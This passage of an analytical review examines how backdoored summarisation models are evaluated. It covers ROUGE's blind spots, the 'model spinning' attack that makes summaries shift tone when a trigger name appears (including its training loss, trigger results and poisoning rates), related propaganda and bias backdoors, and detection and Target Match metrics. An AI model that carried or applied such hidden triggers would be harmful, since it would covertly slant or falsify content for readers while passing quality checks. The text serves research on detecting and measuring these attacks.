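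A drop of 0.13 points would pass such a test only if the differences varied little enough from article to article. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval would extend 0.18 points either side of the measured drop, so the true change could be zero. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would extend only 0.09 points, and the same drop would be significant. Chen and colleagues don't report the standard deviation or a test. Leaving out the test is common. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* cites a survey of 769 translation papers in which fewer than 30% of the recent ones tested for significance.

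A significant result would still apply only to those two trained models, because resampling the articles leaves out the variation between training runs. Deutsch and colleagues met a similar problem when they estimated how well automatic scores agree with human ratings. On one set of CNN/DailyMail ratings, their 95% intervals contained the result for new articles and new summarisers only 70% of the time when they resampled articles alone, and 98% of the time when they resampled summarisers too. To measure the variation between training runs, a researcher would need to train both the poisoned and the unpoisoned model several times. The researcher could then compare the difference in ROUGE between the two groups with the spread within each.

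Li and colleagues scored 200 articles and used ten random seeds, but they report the spread only for summary length. Some of their ROUGE-L changes are hard to explain as effects of the attack. Both poisoned versions of Gemma3-1B scored about two points higher on clean CNN/DailyMail inputs than the unpoisoned version. For Gemma3-12B, they report 52.6 for the unpoisoned model and 32.6 and 31.1 for the poisoned ones. The 52.6 is probably a misprint, since none of the other three unpoisoned models scored above 35.2.

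A non-significant difference does not show that two scores are equal, because a test on 50 articles would find almost no difference significant. To call the scores equal, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be harmless. The whole confidence interval, including training variation, must then lie within that margin.

Choosing a ROUGE margin that is useful against backdoors is hard. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that new systems reported an average gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. A model that added the attacker's word to every clean summary could stay within even a margin that small, and searching the 11,490 outputs for the word is a much easier way to catch it. Ruling out 35 worthless summaries among those outputs would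 take a margin below 0.13 points.

### High scores for text that is not a summary

A user who accepts any model above a minimum ROUGE score could also be misled, because text can score highly without being a summary. To demonstrate this on CNN/DailyMail, Mu and Lim trained a neural network to predict which words of an article would also appear in its reference summary. A simple rule then joined the predicted words into fragments, in the order of the article. One output, about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, includes "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The" as a complete sentence.

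The system also put a string of scrambled symbols in front of the fragments. The symbols have no effect on ROUGE, but they raise BERTScore, which compares two texts using the vectors that the language model BERT assigns to their words. Unlike ROUGE, BERTScore can give credit for a synonym.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues' summariser | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 86.44 |
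| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS, the best summariser compared | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 88.85 |
| Symbols and broken sentences | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 87.80 |

The broken text narrowly beat every real summariser on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-2 was a better guide, since cutting up sentences destroys many word pairs. But the broken text still scored three points higher on ROUGE-2 than See and colleagues' model. Allowing shorter fragments raised ROUGE-1 to 48.18 and lowered ROUGE-2 to 19.84.

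BERTScore gave a single full stop, with no other text, an average score of about 0.892 when Mu and Lim compared it with natural sentences. This is higher than the score of any summariser in the table. Nobody trained this behaviour in, so it is a flaw in the measure rather than an attack like the one on BART, although Mu and Lim call it a backdoor.

A person would reject this output at a glance, and Mu and Lim suggest automatic grammar checks as a defence. On 100 articles, the broken text scored worse than all six summarisers they compared on a measure based on grammar correction. But it scored better than two of them on a second measure, which compares sentence structure with the reference.

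A backdoored summariser can still write grammatical sentences. If the attacker controls training and can tune the model to reach the user's minimum ROUGE score, reaching that score is weak evidence that the summaries are good.

### The quality of the references

Using ROUGE also assumes that the reference is worth imitating. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three people who had written about summarisation rated summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail test articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency and relevance. A summary was coherent if its sentences built on one another, consistent if the article supported it, and relevant if it covered the important points.

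| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's highlights (the reference) | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| See and colleagues' summariser | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

The references scored below BART on every quality. Many contained links or teasers for other stories, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, and the raters treated these as invented content. Each reference also joins what were separate bullet points on the website, so it often reads as a disjointed paragraph.

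In other evaluations, too, people rated the references below other summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers rated summaries of 100 validation articles. The references scored 3.20 for coherence, while two fine-tuned summarisers, BRIO and Pegasus, scored 3.94 and 3.93. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference. *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) reports higher human scores for BART than for the references.

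Both models in a backdoor experiment are scored against the same references, so some of these flaws cancel out in the difference between their scores. They do not cancel if poisoning changes how often the model reproduces them. A model that stopped producing "click here" lines would lose ROUGE points even though its summaries had improved. A model that produced more of them could gain points that hide damage elsewhere.

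### How far ROUGE agrees with readers

Researchers usually measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same systems. Tau is 1 if both rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 if they agree and disagree equally often, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Deutsch and colleagues (2022) compared ROUGE-1 with two sets of human ratings for CNN/DailyMail. Across all pairs of systems, tau was 0.45 for the first set and 0.73 for the second. For pairs less than half a ROUGE-1 point apart, it was 0.08 and 0.0. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 and the raters agreed on about 54% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. The first set had only about 24 such pairs, so this estimate is rough. Deutsch and colleagues attribute most of ROUGE's overall agreement with the raters to easy pairs, with gaps of five to ten points.

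In the one-word attack on BART, every change in ROUGE on clean articles was well under half a point. Changes that small are almost no evidence of whether readers would prefer the clean model, the poisoned one or neither.

Agreement also depends on which quality the raters judge. Using 11 references per article, which favours ROUGE, Fabbri and colleagues found a tau for ROUGE-1 of 0.53 for consistency, 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. For ROUGE-L, tau was at most 0.26 for any quality.

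### Scores that check facts or ask a language model

A factual-consistency score compares a summary with the article, so it needs no reference. *SelfJudge* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, used one on all 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles because ROUGE could not separate the methods under comparison. A language model decides whether the article supports each sentence of the summary, contradicts it or does neither. The score is

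$$\text{FC}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\text{Entailments}_i-\text{Contradictions}_i\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of sentences. A four-sentence summary that the article fully supports scores 1. If an attacker's false claim takes the place of one sentence, the score drops to (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. That is a much clearer signal than ROUGE would give if the claim reused most of the original wording. An isolated insult is less certain to register, because the sentence around it may still be true.

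Averaging hides rare failures here too. If the scores of 35 summaries fell from 1 to 0.5, the mean over the test set would fall by only 0.0015. Labelling each summary as consistent or inconsistent is more useful, since a researcher can count the failures and read them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a strict rule for turning the SummEval ratings into such labels, under which one expert score below 5 makes the summary inconsistent.

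Some newer measures match human ratings better than ROUGE does, at least on news. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 automatic measures, and language models acting as judges, on seven datasets. On the SummEval ratings, tau reached 0.55 for ROUGE-L, 0.53 for BERTScore and 0.65 for SummaC, which checks whether the article supports the summary. A language model's fluency ratings reached 0.76 against human ones. But SummaC's agreement with human ratings almost disappeared on patent summaries, so a good result on news may not carry over to other text.

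Language-model judges often overlook small factual contradictions in fluent text, according to *SAUCE* (2026). This matters for backdoors because an attacker may want only one false detail in a summary. *SAUCE* cites research from 2024 for this weakness, so the best current judges may do better. *Rating Roulette* (2025) concerns judges that are inconsistent with themselves, and such inconsistency would add noise to any comparison of two models.

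*Preserving What Matters* (2026) found in several settings that the scores also tend to bunch together. In Li and colleagues' results on CNN/DailyMail, for example, the judge's average relevance scores all lay between 3.65 and 4.12 out of 5, for both brief summaries and much longer ones. In such a narrow range, a few bad summaries in a thousand would be as hard to find as they are with ROUGE.

### What ROUGE is good for

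ROUGE remains worth reporting, partly because a program can score the whole test set without human help. Rating 100 summaries per model can take people weeks, according to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025). Scoring all 11,490 articles instead of 100 also makes the average far more precise. Deutsch and colleagues found that it cut the variance of a system's score by about 99%.

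The ROUGE formula is public and fixed, so other researchers can check a result or compare a new attack with an old one if they use the same version of the dataset and the same ROUGE settings. Matching these is easier than finding the same raters again or keeping an old language model available as a judge.

ROUGE is also good at detecting general damage. Zhang and colleagues compared models that ranged from very poor to very good, and found a tau of 0.72 between ROUGE-L and human ratings of relevance on CNN/DailyMail. When they compared only large language models, a model that scored more than five points higher than another usually had better human ratings too. If poisoning had made BART repeat itself, stop early or go off topic on most clean articles, its scores would probably have fallen by several points. The small changes that Chen and colleagues report are good evidence against damage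 on that scale.

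## Making summaries more positive while keeping them accurate

A news summary that covers the right events in a warmer tone is less likely to raise suspicion than one that contains an insult or a refusal. Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, at Cornell Tech, trained summarisers to change their tone whenever an article contains a chosen name. They called the attack model spinning, after "spin" in public relations, and first described it in the preprint *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2022) added more datasets and target properties and proposed a detector.

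One of their test articles is a BBC story about a lion that escaped from a South African park soon after a lion elsewhere had killed a tourist. Given the article with the trigger, a model spun towards positive sentiment wrote "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa." A model spun towards negative sentiment also mentioned the earlier mauling. Measured against the BBC's own summary, the positive summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 48.5 and the negative one 42.9, compared with 47.6 for an unpoisoned model's summary.

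### Why the attack needs many acceptable answers

A negative film review has one correct label, so a backdoor that makes a classifier call it positive causes an error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that summarisation allows more freedom, because different people would summarise the same article differently and all be right. A spun model can therefore produce a positive or negative summary and still do what the user wanted.

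The attacker therefore also needs triggered summaries to be of good quality, because positive propaganda fails if it reads as nonsense. Chen and colleagues could show that their offensive word appeared without checking the quality of the rest of the summary. Li and colleagues, however, wanted the long summaries produced by their length backdoor to stay fluent and faithful, so that neither users nor quality monitoring would flag them. The researchers had a language model rate how well each CNN/DailyMail article supported its summary. For one poisoned model, the average was 4.34 out of 5 with the trigger and 4.29 without it.

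### A second model has to judge the tone

No fixed string marks a summary as positive, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure success with another model that classifies each output as a yes or no. For sentiment, they use a classifier trained on Yelp reviews and report the percentage of summaries it labels positive.

The preprint reports sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't define the scale. Its figures match the later percentages almost exactly (0.69 and 69.5% for the trigger "Twitter"), so a sentiment of 0.42 presumably means that the classifier labelled about 42% of the summaries positive.

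A sentiment classifier trained on reviews may not suit other kinds of text. One such classifier labelled 83.6% of an unpoisoned model's patent summaries positive, perhaps because patents describe inventions as useful improvements. A toxicity classifier in the same paper labelled 31.3% of ordinary BBC summaries toxic, which is hard to believe. Such scores can help compare two models, but they are poor estimates of how many summaries a reader would call positive or toxic.

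The same sentiment classifier was also used in training, where it rewarded anything it classed as positive, including text it misclassified. "Badass" could be an example, since it may be praise in a review but is an odd description of an escaped lion. A second, independent measure would help to show whether the tone had really changed. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) changed the tone of summaries openly, by adjusting the models' internal activations, and measured it with both a word list and a trained classifier, which gave similar results.

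### Four aims in one training loss

The training loss for a model spun towards positive sentiment has four parts. In simplified notation it is

$$\ell=\alpha L_{\text{sum}}^{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{pos}}^{\text{trig}}+\frac{1}{c}\left(\alpha L_{\text{sum}}^{\text{trig}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{neg}}^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

$L_{\text{sum}}$ is the ordinary summarisation loss. $L_{\text{pos}}$ is low when the classifier labels the output positive, and $L_{\text{neg}}$ is low when it labels the output negative. In order, the terms train the model to write good summaries of clean articles, positive summaries of triggered articles, good summaries of triggered articles, and summaries of clean articles without a positive slant.

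The weight $\alpha$ balances summarising well against changing the tone, and a larger $c$ gives the last two terms less weight. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $c=4$, for example, the four weights are 0.9, 0.1, 0.225 and 0.025. For summarisation, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mostly set $c$ to 4 and let an algorithm choose $\alpha$ during training. They also tried a grid of other values on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The unpoisoned model scored 41.7 on ROUGE-1, and 41.2% of its summaries were positive.

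| Weights | ROUGE-1, clean | ROUGE-1, triggered | Positive, clean | Positive, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic α, c = 1 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 21.7% | 43.1% |
| Automatic α, c = 2 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 32.8% | 55.5% |
| Automatic α, c = 4 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| Automatic α, c = 8 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 41.0% | 55.8% |
| Automatic α, last two terms removed | 41.5 | 1.8 | 40.8% | 99.5% |
| α = 0.3, c = 4 | 40.9 | 37.5 | 28.0% | 63.9% |
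| α = 0.95, c = 4 | 41.7 | 39.0 | 37.7% | 71.1% |
| α = 0.99, c = 4 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 41.2% | 41.9% |

Without the last two terms, the model stopped summarising triggered articles, as its ROUGE-1 of 1.8 on them shows. The attack still looks nearly perfect on attack success rate and clean ROUGE, the two measures Chen and colleagues reported for their one-word attack.

At $c=1$, the triggered summaries were as good as the unpoisoned model's but hardly more positive. The share of positive summaries on clean articles fell by almost half, probably because the fourth term rewards negative summaries of clean articles rather than unchanged ones. The term may not have been necessary on XSum, since that share stayed near 41% when the researchers removed it.

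The results do not change smoothly with the weights. The triggered share fell from 65.3% to 55.8% when $c$ rose from 4 to 8, although a larger $c$ should leave more room for spin. Chance differences between training runs, or in the automatic choice of $\alpha$, may affect the results as much as $c$ does in this range.

Training length also affects the balance between tone and quality. With "Twitter" as the trigger, sentiment on triggered articles fell from 0.69 after the usual 200,000 updates to 0.49 after 300,000, while ROUGE-1 rose from 39.29 to 41.8. The attacker can choose when to stop training, so a single pair of scores describes one possible compromise.

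### The CNN/DailyMail result

For CNN/DailyMail, the preprint describes one experiment with BART-base and the trigger "Twitter".

| Model and input | ROUGE-1 | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model, clean articles | 42.04 | 0.42 |
| Backdoored model, clean articles | 42.20 | 0.37 |
| Backdoored model, triggered articles | 41.33 | 0.52 |

ROUGE-1 on clean articles, which don't contain the trigger, rose by 0.16 points, so a user who checked only that score would have no reason to reject the model. Sentiment on the clean articles fell by 0.05. If sentiment is the share of positive summaries over all 11,490 test articles, the backdoored model wrote about 570 fewer positive summaries of clean articles.

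The change is too large to be explained by the choice of test articles, because a 95% interval around 42% would extend only about one percentage point either side. The fourth loss term is a likely cause, but each model was trained only once, so some of the change could be ordinary variation between runs. Anyone with the unpoisoned model and a sentiment classifier could have detected the change.

The 2022 paper has a second CNN/DailyMail result, with the default trigger "Bolshevik". The share of positive summaries was 42.7% for the unpoisoned model, 40.2% for the spun model on clean articles and 54.3% for the spun model on triggered ones. ROUGE-1 was 42.2, 42.1 and 40.8, in the same order. Clean summaries again became less positive, but by half as much as in the first result.

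### Comparing the same article with and without the trigger

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evaluate their models by differential testing. For each article, they collect three summaries: the spun model's summary of the clean article, its summary of the same article with the trigger inserted, and the unpoisoned model's summary of the triggered version. Since the rest of the article stays the same, how positive or negative the news is cannot account for a difference in sentiment between the summaries.

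In the preprint's CNN/DailyMail experiment, the spun model scores 0.52 with the trigger and 0.37 without it, so the trigger raises its score by 0.15. Comparing the triggered score with the unpoisoned model's score shows how much more positive the summaries are than they would have been without the attack. The preprint doesn't report the unpoisoned model's score on triggered CNN/DailyMail inputs, but compared with its score of 0.42 on clean inputs, the gain is 0.10. The other 0.05 comes from the spun model's clean summaries being more negative than the unpoisoned model's.

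Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, define a measure of the first kind for chat models that take a fixed stance on some concept, such as a public figure. If $A$ is a set of answers with that stance, the shift is

$$\Delta=P(\text{answer in }A\mid\text{concept present})-P(\text{answer in }A\mid\text{concept absent})$$

This needs no unpoisoned copy of the model, which an outside auditor rarely has. For an actual audit, Min and colleagues look for models that give unusually uniform answers and disagree with other developers' models. They stress that a flagged model may have been poisoned or picked up a bias from ordinary training data.

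One of their experiments shows why the unpoisoned baseline matters. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to be negative about a public figure, and its answers then averaged about 2.0 out of 5 for sentiment on that figure and 3.8 on unrelated subjects. The 1.8-point gap includes any difference that existed before fine-tuning. That difference could be substantial, because their audit also flagged an unaltered Llama model for consistently negative answers about the same person.

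Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, put the unpoisoned model into the formula. Their attack success rate difference (ASRD) is

$$\text{ASRD}=\left|\text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{unpoisoned}}\right|$$

with both models tested on the same triggered inputs. When the trigger was an inserted word, a poisoned sentiment classifier had an ASR of 100% and an unpoisoned one 8.92%. When the trigger was a poetic writing style, a poisoned hate-speech classifier had an ASR of 90.04%, but an unpoisoned one already had 88.55%. The backdoor accounted for only 1.5 points. Rewriting a text as poetry can change its meaning or make it unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier may get it wrong without any backdoor.

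For spun summarisers, the measured difference in sentiment should keep its sign, since an attack that made summaries less positive would otherwise count as a success. On XSum, the trigger name did not affect the unpoisoned model's sentiment, which was 0.41 with and without it. But inserting the name into the articles lowered that model's ROUGE-1 from 41.63 to 41.01, so some of the ROUGE lost on triggered articles is a side effect of editing them.

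The way the trigger name is inserted into the article also affects the results. The preprint replaces a random word with it, while the 2022 paper mostly replaces another name that occurs in both the article and the reference summary. With random replacement in training, the model learned never to mention the trigger name in its summaries, an omission that would look odd in a story about that person or company. Replacing a name instead raised the share of positive summaries from 60.5% to 65.3% and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.3 points.

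### Single words and longer names as triggers

The preprint compares 15 triggers on XSum, of which eight are below.

| Trigger | ROUGE-1, clean | ROUGE-1, triggered | Sentiment, clean | Sentiment, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 41.63 | 41.01 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Twitter | 41.71 | 39.29 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Mozilla | 41.83 | 39.34 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Minsky | 41.88 | 40.92 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
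| Crystal Palace | 41.71 | 40.77 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| United Nations | 41.73 | 40.94 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| David Attenborough | 41.79 | 40.95 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Bale Group | 41.81 | 39.74 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Marsha Mellow (invented) | 41.71 | 39.43 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Neither the number of words in a name nor how common it is explains the pattern. Five of the six real two-word names reached only 0.49 to 0.52, compared with 0.69 for "Twitter", but "Bale Group" reached 0.68, and the single words "Minsky" and "Studebaker" reached only 0.52 and 0.50. "Mozilla" is rare in the dataset but did as well as "Twitter".

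The triggers fall into two groups of seven, with one invented name between them at a sentiment score of 0.62. The stronger group had sentiment scores of 0.68 to 0.70 and ROUGE-1 of 39.3 to 39.7, while the weaker group had sentiment scores of 0.49 to 0.52 and ROUGE-1 of about 41. Perhaps training tended to settle on one of two compromises between tone and quality, whatever the name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report one result per trigger, so testing this would require several runs with the same name.

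The unpoisoned model's scores also help show how much of each drop in the ROUGE column is due to the spin. Inserting a trigger lowered that model's score by 0.62 points. "Twitter" lowered the spun model's score by 2.42 points, so about 1.8 of those are due to the spin. "David Attenborough" lowered it by 0.84, of which only about 0.2 is due to the spin. The correction is rough for longer names, because the preprint has a single triggered baseline for all 15 triggers.

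### Other target properties, datasets and tasks

The 2022 paper also spins XSum summaries towards negative sentiment, toxicity, insults, and support for the idea of "success" or "disaster". A separate classifier judges each group of properties.

| Target property | Unpoisoned model | Spun model, triggered | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 58.8% | 73.6% | 14.8 |
| Positive sentiment | 41.2% | 65.3% | 24.1 |
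| Toxicity | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 |
| Support for "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% | 38.3 |
| Support for "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | 28.8 |
| Insult | 8.0% | 21.4% | 13.4 |

Negative sentiment had the highest success rate but the second-smallest gain, because the classifier already labelled most news summaries negative. The "disaster" target succeeded less than half the time but had the largest gain. The "success" target lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.9 points on triggered articles, roughly twice the loss for positive sentiment or toxicity, and by 0.9 points on clean articles.

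A high baseline also limits how much an attack can add. If 83.6% of the unpoisoned model's summaries are already positive, the largest possible gain is 16.4 percentage points. The last column below shows the gain divided by that maximum.

| Dataset | ROUGE-1 change, triggered | Positive, unpoisoned | Positive, spun, clean | Positive, spun, triggered | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
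| XSum (BBC news) | −1.5 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 24.1 | 41% |
| CNN/DailyMail | −1.3 | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 11.6 | 20% |
| SAMSum (dialogues) | −1.5 | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 23.5 | 49% |
| BIGPATENT (patents) | −0.2 | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% | 8.1 | 49% |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | −3.7 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 2.5 | 5% |

BIGPATENT has the highest success rate of the five datasets, at 91.7%, but the attack accounts for only 8.1 points of that. The trigger makes a 47.4-point difference in the spun model, mostly because clean summaries had become far less positive. ROUGE-1 on those clean summaries fell by just 0.7 points. The attack largely failed on Newsroom, yet it lowered ROUGE more there than on any other dataset.

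The gain on CNN/DailyMail is about half that on XSum. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the CNN/DailyMail model for half as many updates, but this does not obviously explain the difference, because longer training weakened the spin on XSum. The difference may be due to summaries of several sentences having more bad news to report than single-sentence ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also note that some articles have no summary that is both coherent and positive, and that the trigger works better in some positions than in others.

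Chat models can leave even less room for a positive slant. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 models to be positive or negative about three topics and had another language model score the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. The best positive attack lowered this only to 0.10, while the strongest negative attack raised it to 0.61. They also found that the original model gave the positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones, so its low starting score may only partly explain why the positive attacks had so little effect.

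The results for other tasks fit the argument that spinning needs many acceptable answers. When a model could continue a news text freely, the trigger raised the share of positive outputs from 48.3% to 94.4%. In translation, which leaves less choice, the share rose from 31.2% to 53.6% for German–English and from 34.5% to 48.1% for Russian–English, while BLEU fell by 7.3 and 4.5 points respectively. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the loss of quality to short inputs, where changing one word can alter the meaning, and to random placement of the trigger in training. The tasks also used different models and weights, so the comparison is loose.

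### How many summaries are both positive and good?

We can't work out how many summaries were both good and positive from an average ROUGE-1 of 40.2 and a positive share of 65.3%. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a related attack on models that answer questions about images, and counts an answer as successful only if it has the attacker's chosen property and responds correctly to the user. A similar measure for summaries would count those that are positive and pass a quality test.

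Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov came close to this when they used a spun model to produce poisoned training data. They generated summaries for XSum training articles with the trigger and kept those with a sentiment score of at least 0.5 and ROUGE-1 of at least 30. That left 79,960 summaries from 204,045 articles, or 39%. Many ordinary summaries also score below 30 on ROUGE-1, so the 39% would have to be compared with the unpoisoned model's result on the same test.

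A summary can pass a ROUGE threshold and still be false. In one of the preprint's examples, a model spun towards positive sentiment wrote that Michelin had bought a Scottish tyre business "for £1.5bn". The article gives no price and puts the acquired firm's annual sales at £28 million. Another spun summary described "a strong sense of optimism" in West Lothian and set the scene on the River Clyde, which the article never mentions. It scored 37.3 on ROUGE-1, while the unpoisoned model's summary scored 32.1.

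Unpoisoned summarisers invent details too. The one in the lion example wrongly placed the Karoo National Park in the north-east of South Africa. Testing whether spin makes this worse would require counting false statements in the poisoned and unpoisoned models' summaries of the same triggered articles, which neither paper does. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that useful propaganda has to be plausible but not necessarily true, so they considered ROUGE sufficient.

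Experiments by Braun and colleagues suggest that a summary's tone can shift somewhat before the summary becomes less accurate. Their datasets included CNN/DailyMail news articles. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ROUGE and BERTScore stayed stable under moderate steering in either direction. Under strong steering, models sometimes made up positive events to fit the tone. Simply asking for an optimistic summary changed the tone less in small models, with almost no loss of quality.

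### Passing the spin on and removing it

Most of these results assume an attacker who controls training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a fresh model on the original XSum data plus the 79,960 spun summaries, as a victim of data poisoning would. On triggered articles, 53.7% of its summaries were positive, a gain of 12.5 points, compared with 24.1 when the attacker controlled training. The poisoning rate was 28%, about 140 times the highest rate that Chen and colleagues used on BART, and they report no results for lower rates.

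Training on clean data removes most of the spin. In the preprint, 50,000 further updates reduced sentiment on triggered articles to 0.45, close to the unpoisoned 0.41, and left ROUGE unchanged. Setting a random 10% of the model's attention weights to zero before this training reduced the number of updates needed to 5,000. Sentiment was again 0.45, and ROUGE-1 on triggered articles was 39.95.

The 2022 paper counts a very similar result as spin that carried over, and so as a success for the attacker. After a victim fine-tuned a spun model on clean XSum data, 44.8% of its summaries of triggered articles were positive, compared with 41.2% for an unpoisoned model. The gain is only 3.6 points, some of which may be chance.

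The proposed detector needs only the ability to run the model. The defender inserts each name from a list of suspects into many articles, and measures how far the summaries change on average by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. A name is suspicious if

$$\frac{x-M}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}>2.24$$

where $x$ is the average change for that name, $M$ is the median over all the names, and MAD is the median distance from $M$. The defender does not have to know which property the attacker chose, but the trigger has to be on the list.

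Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the detector with a list of 40 company names on three models that had different target properties but the same trigger, "Twitter". It identified the poisoned models and the trigger. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because its meaning is close to that of "Twitter". If the scores were independent and normally distributed, each harmless name would have a 1.25% chance of crossing the threshold, so testing 40 names on an unpoisoned model would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

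## Counting the attacker's phrases on triggered and clean inputs

A program can search a summary for particular words, though not for a positive tone. *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of search to measure attack success. It also searches the summaries of clean inputs, which gives the false activation rate that is missing from the BART experiments. *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) tests more triggers and argues for the measure in detail.

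Jiang and colleagues argue that attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy cannot be applied directly to generated text, which may contain only part of the target output, and that no established measures existed to replace them. This overstates the problem a little, because Chen and colleagues adapted ASR to summaries by checking whether the output contained the target.

### Target Match

The researcher first picks a set of target phrases $T$ from the target output, leaving out common words. For a test set $D$, where $M(x)$ is the model's summary of article $x$, the measure is

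$$\text{Target Match}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbb{I}\{t\in M(x)\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the phrase appears in the summary and 0 if it does not. Each summary's score is the share of target phrases it contains, and Target Match is the average score over all summaries. The 2024 paper calls this average P-Target Match (P for "poisoned") on triggered inputs, where a high value means a successful attack. On clean inputs it is C-Target Match, a form of false activation rate.

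In an invented example, an attacker wants every triggered summary to contain "Velden ferry", "amber protocol" and "ninth audit". A researcher runs four articles through the model, with and without the trigger.

| Article | Phrases found, triggered | Score | Phrases found, clean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warning | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football transfer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Court case | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
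| Film review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target Match | | 0.58 | | 0.08 |

Counting only summaries that contain all three phrases would give 50% success and no false activations, while counting any summary with at least one phrase would give 75% success and 25% false activation. With a single target phrase, the three rules give the same result, and P-Target Match is the same as Chen and colleagues' containment test.

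### ROUGE against the target output

Another way to measure success is to compare triggered summaries with the target output using ROUGE. Jiang and colleagues object that this score can be high even when the attack fails. In one of their examples, the attacker wants the model to write "The following news is fake:" before the correct summary. The correct summary has 17 words, so the target output has 22. If the model ignores the trigger and writes only the correct summary, ROUGE-1 is 2 × 17 / (17 + 22) = 0.87, compared with 1 for a successful attack. With "The following news is fake" as the only target phrase, Target Match is 0 for the failed attack and 1 for the successful one.

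The problem gets worse with longer summaries. For a 56-word reference, the average length on CNN/DailyMail, the failed attack would score 96.

In a second example, the attacker wants every number replaced with 0.1234. The model leaves the numbers out instead, so a sentence about the first race of the modern Olympics loses its year and its distance. ROUGE-1 against the target output is 91 and Target Match is 0. Jiang and colleagues count this as a failed attack, which is fair given the attacker's aim, but Target Match does not measure the damage to the summary.

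Both examples assume that the model reproduces the publisher's summary almost word for word, which real summarisers rarely do. Suppose it writes a different 17-word summary of the prison story, sharing six words with the reference. Its ROUGE score against the target output would be 31 without the false label and 50 with it. The successful attack looks weak because the score depends more on how closely the summary follows the reference than on whether it contains the label. Target Match is still 0 without the label and 1 with it.

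Jiang and colleagues give a third example, from text completion. A poisoned model completes a sentence from an email in 24 words and then adds the attacker's eight-word sentence. The output contains the attacker's whole sentence, but its ROUGE-1 against that sentence is only 2 × 8 / (32 + 8) = 0.40 because the other 24 words lower the score. The bridge summary with a refusal in the middle scored low for the same reason.

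### Searching the clean summaries

The model can also add the same false label when the trigger is absent. If it does so on the clean prison story, the summary has a ROUGE score of 87 against the correct one, but C-Target Match is 1. Jiang and colleagues argue that a researcher who looked only at clean ROUGE would take this for good performance and call the attack stealthy.

The example is less convincing if the researcher also has an unpoisoned model for comparison, which is needed to measure the change in clean quality. A fall from 100 to 87 would be obvious. For the summary that shares six words with the reference, adding the label lowers ROUGE-1 by 4.5 points, so a model that added it to every clean summary would still stand out. If the model added the label to only one clean summary in a hundred, the average score would barely change, but a search for the label would still find it.

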